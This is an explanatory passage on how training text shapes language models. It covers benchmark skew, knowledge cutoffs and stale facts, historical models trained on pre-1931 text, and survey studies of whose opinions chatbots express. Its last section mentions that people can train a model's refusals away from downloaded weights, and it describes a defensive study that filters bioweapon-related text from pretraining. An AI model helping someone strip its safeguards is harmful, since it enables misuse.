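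Translating a test doesn't solve this problem. *Whose Facts Count?* cites a study that found that 84.9% of the geographic questions in MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, were about North America or Europe. A Hindi translation of those questions tests whether a model can use Hindi, but not what it knows about India.

Other rankings, such as Chatbot Arena's, depend on votes from users, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. The audit sampled 600 conversations from a 2023 collection associated with the site. Of these, 458 (76.3%) were in English, 11 were in Chinese, and one each was in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that English speakers make up 25.9% of internet users. The site's users may have changed since 2023, but with a mix of languages like this, a model could give false answers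 to everyone who wrote in Hindi and its overall ranking would hardly change.

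## The date at which the training data ends

A model that has learned the founding date of a Colombian municipality can go on giving it correctly for years because the date never changes, but many other facts do. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. A model whose training data ended in 2024 still has the old divisions in its weights.

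Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Coverage of events becomes sparse well before that date, because people keep writing about an event for years. A flood in March leads to news reports that month, and later to an inquiry, court cases and a paragraph in an encyclopedia. If collection stops in April, the training data includes only the first reports. Repeated crawls add to the imbalance, because they can collect a page that has been online for years many times, but a page from last month only once.

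van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a family of open models with data up to December 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

Recall depends on repetition, so models should know least about the last months before the cutoff. Results from Vietnam's reform of its provinces and wards fit this. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 could name the new province for all 29 old provinces that had merged into one with a different name. For renamed wards, they gave the new name only 40% and 65% of the time, respectively, even when the question mentioned the reform. Some answers were empty, so the models may know more than these figures suggest. Wards are also obscure at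 any date, so timing is only part of the reason for the lower scores.

### Old versions of pages

Old copies of pages also make a model's knowledge less current. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this with Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. They took monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured models' perplexity on the beginning of each version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a lower value means better prediction. If a model has its lowest perplexity on the March 2020 versions, it probably learned mostly from versions close to those. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

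Three model families trained on a corpus called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from March 2020. The Pile's own copy of Wikipedia, which its makers included three times, dates from that month. The developers of RedPajama included a copy from March 2023, but their model did best on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023.

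Most of the old versions came from web crawls. Even a new crawl contains many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and programs that remove duplicates often miss versions with small differences. The RefinedWeb corpus excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included Wikipedia text from elsewhere. Removing duplicates can even move a model's effective cutoff earlier, as happened when developers trained Pythia without the Pile's extra copies of Wikipedia.

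A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still have training data about 2022, but where an article has changed, the data contains more of the old version than the new one. If the article gives a tax rate, the model may output the 2019 rate even though its developers state a cutoff in 2023.

### Measuring cutoffs in later models

van Adrichem and colleagues found a clue to the cutoff in verb tenses. A model will usually continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2040 there" with "will". They looked for the first year in which present and future verbs were more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, this year was off by an average of 0.85 years from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for estimates from the perplexity method. But perplexity isn't necessarily the worse tool, because Cheng and colleagues weren't trying to find out when collection stopped. Much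 of the 2.71-year gap is probably the effect they discovered, that a model's Wikipedia text can be years older than its newest data.

Both methods need access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked chatbots 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. The table compares the dates of these drops with the cutoffs that the developers stated and those that the models gave when asked.

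| Model | Drops in score | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 | April 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2023 | July 2024 | September 2021 |

All three models gave a date earlier than the one the developer gave. A model can't look up when its training data ended, and the texts about language models in that data are mostly about older ones.

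Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops reflect different stages of training. However, their results show a drop in February 2023 for at least thirteen models from nine companies. Nine companies are unlikely to have reached the end of a training stage in the same month, so the questions may get harder from that point.

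### Old answers to present-day questions

A model may learn about a change and still not apply it. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on Vietnam's reform. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 of them placed at least half of a set of old addresses in the right new province. Without that mention, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month corrected most of them, and six then got every address right.

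Phan and Nguyen didn't examine any training data, but the loss may explain their result. For decades, nearly every text that mentioned one of these addresses put it in the old province, so a model that predicts text well will do the same. When the question includes a recent date, the newer texts are a better guide to what comes next.

A question that names an abolished district could be read as a question about the old map. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 seem to read it that way, because they usually gave the new province first when the question used a ward's new name. But a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

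Many chatbot operators put today's date in the instructions that precede a conversation. Putting the date there helped less than putting it in the question. With intermediate reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

A model with no date in its prompt has to guess the year. van Adrichem and colleagues had the OLMo 2 base models continue texts about the current year, and the models' average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016. After training on example answers in which 2023 was the most common year, the models answered 2023. This is still a poor guess, because companies release models months after the training data ends and people then use them for a year or more. Putting a different date in the prompt changed the year that the models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%.

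### Rejecting and believing later news

The pretraining data for Google's Gemini 3 ended in 2024. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model, which did not yet have internet access, that the year was 2025. It accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. In January 2026, WIRED asked several chatbots about the United States raid that had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro a few hours earlier. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

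ChatGPT's weights would have been the same whether or not the raid took place, as with the green and blue cupboards. At most, ChatGPT could reasonably infer from them that such a raid was unlikely, since countries rarely capture each other's presidents. Its mistake was to deny outright that the raid had happened.

Models can also rely too readily on the text they are given. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models true and false news passages about events after their cutoffs, and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. The models gave the correct answer after 72% to 87% of the true passages and the false answer after 72% to 94% of the false ones. GPT-5.1 adopted 92% of the false answers about events after its cutoff but only 43% of those about earlier events, for which it had often learned the right answer.

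### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can study cutoffs more cleanly by training a model only on text written before a date in the distant past, since they know what happened afterwards. Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1930 doesn't work well. Phan and Nguyen cite a 2025 study of models without intermediate reasoning, in which such instructions suppressed knowledge related to a later event in only about 19% of cases.

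Talkie, one of the largest of these historical models, has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, economic historians have made Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

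Luo and colleagues asked five historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The table shows how often each model gave correct information beyond what was in the question, for events before and after its cutoff.

| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
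| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The models showed almost no knowledge of events after the cutoff date, as intended. For the smaller models, this is only weak evidence that the training data contained no text from after that date, because they showed almost no knowledge of earlier events either.

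Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on FineWeb, with the same design and amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but the twin did better on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. Some of the rest probably comes from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, models trained on machine-read old books learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to 70%.

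### Keeping later text out

Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training data was meant to end earlier. Its developers used a filter to remove documents with signs of a later date, but some got through. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and library records can give the wrong year.

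Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same kind of dating error. The library's date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 could pass the filter.

Levine and colleagues found that programs that transcribe scanned pages with a vision-language model sometimes insert modern facts into old text. They used older software instead, even though it makes more spelling errors.

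Post-training is another source of leaks, because the example answers usually come from present-day people or models. Levine and colleagues made examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge Talkie's answers. An earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building each example answer from a passage written before 1913 and allowing only words from that passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

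### What a better reasoner could have predicted

Leaks matter because they look like foresight. If Talkie's corpus had contained no later text, its answer about Roosevelt would have been a remarkable prediction. A careful reader in 1930 could have known that there would be a presidential election in 1932, because the law required one, and might have given Roosevelt, then governor of New York, a fair chance of winning. But no text from 1930 could have settled who would win.

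One way to separate these cases is to measure surprise, which is the loss expressed in bits. On average,

surprise = uncertainty that the text leaves + cost of the model's wrong probabilities

Suppose the evidence available in 1930 made two candidates equally likely to win an election. A perfect reasoner would give each a probability of 0.5, and its surprise would be 1 bit whoever won. A model that gave one candidate 0.9 would average about 1.74 bits over many such elections. A better model could avoid the extra 0.74 bits but not the first bit.

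Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprisal, meaning how improbable a text is according to the model, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, a modern model's surprisal hardly changed across the centuries, so descriptions of recent events aren't inherently harder to predict. But some of Talkie's surprisal must come from new words and names rather than from the events.

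These measurements don't separate the two parts of the total surprise. If a larger model trained on the same clean corpus had lower surprise, the difference would have been avoidable. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with size.

Scientific discoveries are a more promising test than elections, because the evidence for them is sometimes in print before they are made. *GPT-1905*, a model trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, has learned about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Einstein worked out special relativity in 1905 largely from physics that others had published, so the model's failure to derive it reflects limits in both its reasoning and its corpus. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity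 as Einstein did in 1915. None of these models has come close to a discovery like that.

Talkie's best results so far are in programming. Its prompt contained some example programs in Python, a language invented decades after the model's cutoff. One of them shifts each letter of a message forward by five places, and Talkie wrote the program that decodes the message by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The prompt had to supply the rules of Python because no text from 1930 could have contained them, but any old arithmetic book explained that subtraction undoes addition. All of Talkie's correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

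### The attitudes of the period

Historical models also reproduce the attitudes of their time, and Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie's answers can be offensive. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using it to talking to an educated gentleman, which is what one would expect from a corpus of published writing. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, many of them published in the United States. Luo and colleagues describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". Farm labourers, for example, probably wrote few of the books in the corpus, so their opinions are likely to be underrepresented.

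Developers can't easily correct these attitudes without spoiling the experiment, because modern example answers would bring in modern values and knowledge. Some modern values may already have leaked in. Developers can tell from its date that the Civil Rights Act doesn't belong in a model of 1913, but Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are much harder to detect, because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge whether a person of the time could have given them.

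## Whose opinions and values models express

It is easy to guess whose attitudes a model trained on old library books will express, because few kinds of people wrote those books. It is harder with a current chatbot, which learns from far more writers, then from raters, and then from rules its developer chose. Researchers have mostly studied whose views a chatbot expresses by giving it the same opinion polls that people answer. Even if a model has no opinions of its own, its answers may resemble some people's more than others', which matters to anyone who uses it to draft a speech or decide how to vote.

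### Putting a poll to a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, health and privacy. Each prompt contains a question and its lettered answers. The researchers keep only the model's next-token probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and so on, and scale them to add up to 100%. (They treat "Refused" separately.) They compare this distribution with the answers of the American public, or of one of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

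Most poll answers have an order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would be closer to them than one that always chose "not at all". To take account of this, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1. The representativeness score is the average over all questions of

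1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose people's answers and a model's are

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The model has 10% at A and people have 40%, so 30% has to move between A and B. The model has 30% at A and B together and people have 70%, so 40% has to move between B and C. Another 30% has to move between C and D. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 out of a possible 3, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

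A model can therefore score 0.67 with opinions that are the reverse of the public's, and one that gave each option 25% would score 0.83. Because scores that sound high can be poor, comparisons between groups are more informative than any single score.

### American groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and 60 demographic groups within it. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the public overall than any model's were. For most of the models, the match with the public was about as close as the match between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

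The table shows scores for two of OpenAI's models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

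The later model matched every group in the table less well than the earlier one, but the match worsened least for liberals and the rich. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, which is right in relative terms. Much of the decline probably comes from overconfidence, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Americans, including Democrats.

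The models' political lean also varied by subject. Models that were liberal overall were closer to conservatives on religion. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

### Countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to one of Anthropic's models. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were unlike everyone's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians in the survey chose that answer.

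Telling the model which country to answer for brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but could also make it overstate how common a view was there. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. In the second case, it gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. When the questions were translated into Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

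Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a "cultural map". One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five OpenAI models they tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, were closest on the map to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

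They then had the models answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The table gives GPT-4o's distance on the map from some of these places.

| Country or territory | No country given | Answering as a resident |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average | 2.42 | 1.57 |

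Naming the country brought the model's answers closer to residents' answers for 71% of places. But GPT-4o's answers were much closer to Finns' answers when the prompt didn't mention Finland. GPT-4o may exaggerate whatever is distinctive about a country, as Anthropic's model did with Russia, though the distances alone don't show the direction of the error.

The most recent replication is in Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). The paper cites a 2023 study by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, who found that models' answers on psychological measures are outliers by world standards and most resemble those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

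Nguyen and Ahmad gave Tao and colleagues' questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Llama 3.1, for example, did not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion. The other ten were on the self-expression side.

This result is less specific than being next to Finland. Two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen scored so high on the secular axis that they fell outside the map as drawn, and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 on the self-expression axis, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o. "Western" doesn't describe such positions very well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the twelve released after 2024, had the second-lowest self-expression score of the ten. The lean may be weakening in newer models, but one model is not enough to show it.

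### Makers and languages

People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a more natural request in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

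American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and environmental causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more like Grok than Gemini.

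One weakness of this design is that each model graded its own descriptions. If a Chinese model wrote the same neutral paragraph as an American one but graded it more harshly, the result would look like a difference in opinion about the person. Having one model grade all the descriptions would have removed this problem, but that model's leanings would have affected every result.

Newer studies disagree about how much the developer's country matters. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with Baidu's ErnieBot and found that they expressed distinct cultural perspectives. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritized values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favored harmony. But *Faithful or evasive?* (2026), a study of how models translate Chinese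 political texts, cites an evaluation in which models grouped more by how their developers had post-trained them than by nationality. The gap between Gemini and Grok fits that result.

The language of the prompt also affects the opinions a model expresses. Buyl and colleagues found that prompts in Russian brought out a more critical attitude to the West, and prompts in Chinese a more favourable attitude to people who support China. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* (2026), models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and recommended a therapist more often, when they were given the same information in English rather than Chinese.

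This is compatible with Durmus and colleagues' finding about questions in Russian. They measured whose answers the model's were closest to, and a model can move some way towards Russian opinion while still being nearer to American opinion. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They likewise argue that being good at a language doesn't necessarily give a model the values of its speakers.

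### Do the answers measure opinions?

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes the most damaging criticism of these surveys. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models had a substantial bias in how often they picked the answer labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers, base models gave almost equal probability to every option on every question. For example, most Americans say they have not given birth in the past year, but these models gave "yes" and "no" almost equal probability.

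An evenly split model will appear to best represent the group whose answers are most evenly split. In the example above, such a model scored 0.83 with people who answered 40, 30, 20 and 10%. With a second group that answered 30, 25, 25 and 20%, it would score 0.95, even though its answers didn't depend on the question.

Something like this may explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers best matched those of poor people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same polls, these groups' answers are the closest to an even split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, which the models matched badly, are the furthest from an even split.

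Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the answers in different orders, and their results held. A preference for the letter A therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model that splits its answers evenly would match the same groups in any order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues used and the international surveys that Durmus and colleagues used, so it is not limited to questions about sex or childbirth, where an even split is reasonable because a language model has no sex and can't give birth.

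The criticism is weaker for post-trained models, whose answers varied more from question to question. Their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census overall, but they were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Order effects can also be larger than the differences researchers want to measure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had a model answer as a liberal or as a conservative, and put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With the options in their original order, the averages were 0.48 for the liberal and 0.44 for the conservative. Reversing the order lowered them to 0.26 and 0.27.

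In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how forced choices and wording affect models' answers. The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and has no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models told them to pick an answer. Without that instruction, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked one. In a sample of the answers that didn't fit the format, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

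When Röttger and colleagues did force a choice, small changes in wording changed the results a lot. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved it further on the political compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write opinion pieces or blog posts on the same propositions. On about a third of them, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test mostly disagreed in writing. The reverse never happened, so part of the change looks like a general tendency to agree in one format and disagree in the other.

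They recommend testing models in the setting that matters and limiting claims about a model's leanings to that setting. A hospital that wants to know how a chatbot talks about abortion should read what it writes to patients.

This criticism can be partly answered. When Röttger and colleagues gave two models ten wordings of the prompt, both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass every time, though their positions within it changed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by David Rozado, who found that models lean the same way on different political tests. But if those tests share a format, they may also share its distortions. Buyl and colleagues' results are better evidence because their models were only describing people, not taking a test.

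Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the noise. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, and compared the total with how much the models differed from each other. The total was larger in 42% of cases. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as GPT-4o is from the average country.

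The ratio compares the noise with the spread between models, so it will be high whenever the models agree with each other, even if they are all far from Jordan. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a claim that one model is more Western than another, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the models as a group lean Western.

### Text, raters and developers

Tao and colleagues mention three possible reasons why OpenAI's models lean towards the values of rich Western countries: the questions were in English, the training text was skewed, or the developers' own values influenced the models. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these three factors.

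Comparing base models with post-trained ones should help. Santurkar and colleagues thought the base models from both companies matched the same groups because they had learned from similar pools of internet writers. That is plausible, and quality filters that favour writing from wealthy areas may also have contributed. But the even-split explanation accounts for the result without the text playing any part. Buyl and colleagues' comparison of languages is better evidence that the text has an effect. A model has the same weights whichever language a user writes in, so the differences presumably reflect what people write in each language, including what governments publish.

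The evidence is mixed on whether post-training changes whose opinions a model matches. The groups that OpenAI's later models matched best resemble the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn that these models may have had different raters. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. AI21's post-trained model matched much the same groups as the base models. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human feedback did not strongly affect whose opinions their model matched.

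Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the project managers and clients who commission ratings often choose which values the raters should prioritise. Replacing the raters with a representative sample of the public might therefore change less than one would expect.

In many post-training methods, raters influence the model through a reward model, a separate network that learns from their choices to give each answer a score. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

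e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to 493 of Santurkar and colleagues' questions. It converted the scores into percentages with the same kind of formula and compared them with the answers of different groups.

The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, and it reached 0.91 for income groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, and people with extreme political views ranked low. Instructions to favour a particular group didn't change the pattern.

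If raters' preferences had led chatbots to express the views of liberal, highly educated people, we would expect reward models to lean the same way. Yang found nearly the opposite, though not in the reward models behind OpenAI's chatbots. Her ranking also closely resembles the one an even split would produce, with poor people near the top and people with strong views near the bottom. Until someone rules out that explanation, the ranking is weak evidence that reward models have absorbed the opinions of Southerners.

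### Speaking as a member of a group

Some companies and researchers replace survey participants with models told to answer as, say, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this practice with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models. They checked whether the models' answers were more like those of each group's members or those of outsiders trying to answer as members would.

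Each group had 24 comparisons on the question of what it is like to have a certain identity in America, with six measures of similarity for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect mostly disappeared for White people but remained for the other two groups. When GPT-4 gave its view on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see the crowds at the border. Few blind people would start there, though sighted people might imagine that blindness shapes someone's politics in this way.

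Wang and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the text. People rarely state on web pages which groups they belong to, except in cases such as the self-descriptions in *AboutMe*. When a page does mention "a blind person", its writer is at least as likely to be sighted as blind. A model may have been trained on thousands of posts by blind people about rent and football with nothing to connect them to blindness, and more text of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

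Prompting with names instead of identity labels partly helps, since authors' names often appear next to their writing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Names for White people helped less.

The models' answers for each group also varied less than people's did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 usually covered only three of five possible positions. Its non-binary characters complained about people ignoring their pronouns, whereas the real participants also disagreed about which pronouns to use and who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's.

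Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the training loss, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That doesn't seem right for pretraining, where a model minimizes loss by expressing each view as often as writers do. Post-training is a more likely cause, given the high probability text-davinci-003 assigned to its top answers. All four models Wang and colleagues tested had some form of post-training, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

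A model can also encode an identity internally without a measurable change in its writing. In Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, a small Google model wrote introductions to research articles as British or Chinese academics. A classifier identified the nationality from the model's internal states 97% of the time, which is not very surprising because the prompt stated it. The finished texts showed no significant differences between the two nationalities.

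### What fair representation would mean

These studies compare models with populations, but developers still have to decide what to aim for. Santurkar and colleagues say that their score is not a target, because a model that matched the public perfectly would also match its racist views.

Developers could still try to match a model's opinions to their shares in the population. Nobody elected the developers, so they have no obvious right to exclude a view that 40% of people hold, and anyone can check the match against a poll. But the developer has to choose a population, and the shares would be very different for Americans, for the world and for the company's users. It is also unclear how an individual user would benefit. A model that opposed the death penalty in 40% of its conversations and supported it in the rest could reflect public opinion, but it would not help a user decide what to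 think about the issue.

Alternatively, a model could set out the range of reasonable views each time, as many of the models did when Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing them to choose. Every user would then see that people disagree, and why. But someone would still have to decide which views are reasonable and how much space each one gets. Buyl and colleagues doubt there is a neutral way to do this. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs open competition between viewpoints. They would rather have many models with different leanings than one that claims to have none, and they want regulators to require openness about design choices and prevent monopolies. Having many models works better for a society than for a person who uses only one chatbot.

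Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that models should adapt to the user. Good advice about a wedding or a funeral depends on local customs, and they think some of what researchers call bias is desirable because it lets a model take a particular cultural point of view. Ziems and colleagues note that personalisation also gives users some control, but Santurkar and colleagues worry about echo chambers. A model that adapts to a user's group also has to know what the group is like. If it doesn't, a Finn might get worse answers once her chatbot worked out where she lived.

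For questions of fact, accuracy should come before opinion. Whether a vaccine is safe doesn't depend on how many people think so, and no group benefits when a model repeats the group's mistakes. This standard can't settle whether the death penalty is wrong, but it does apply to reports of what people believe. Someone who asks what Russians think about sex outside marriage should hear that about 42% find it acceptable and 31% don't. Someone who wants the arguments needs the range of views, and someone planning a wedding in Kazan needs local advice. The model's answer that almost no Russian finds it acceptable would not have helped any of these people.

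## Deliberate changes to the training text

Researchers can isolate the influence of the training text by changing the text and keeping the rest of the training the same. Surveys of finished chatbots couldn't separate that influence from the influence of the raters and developers.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers usually train chatbots to refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, but anyone who can download a model's weights can train the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning the relevant biology in the first place. They trained several models with the same design and 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on an ordinary corpus. For another, they deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms typical of research on dangerous germs, which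 removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They used some of the remaining documents twice to keep the amount of training the same.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but tends to accompany more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they made versions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

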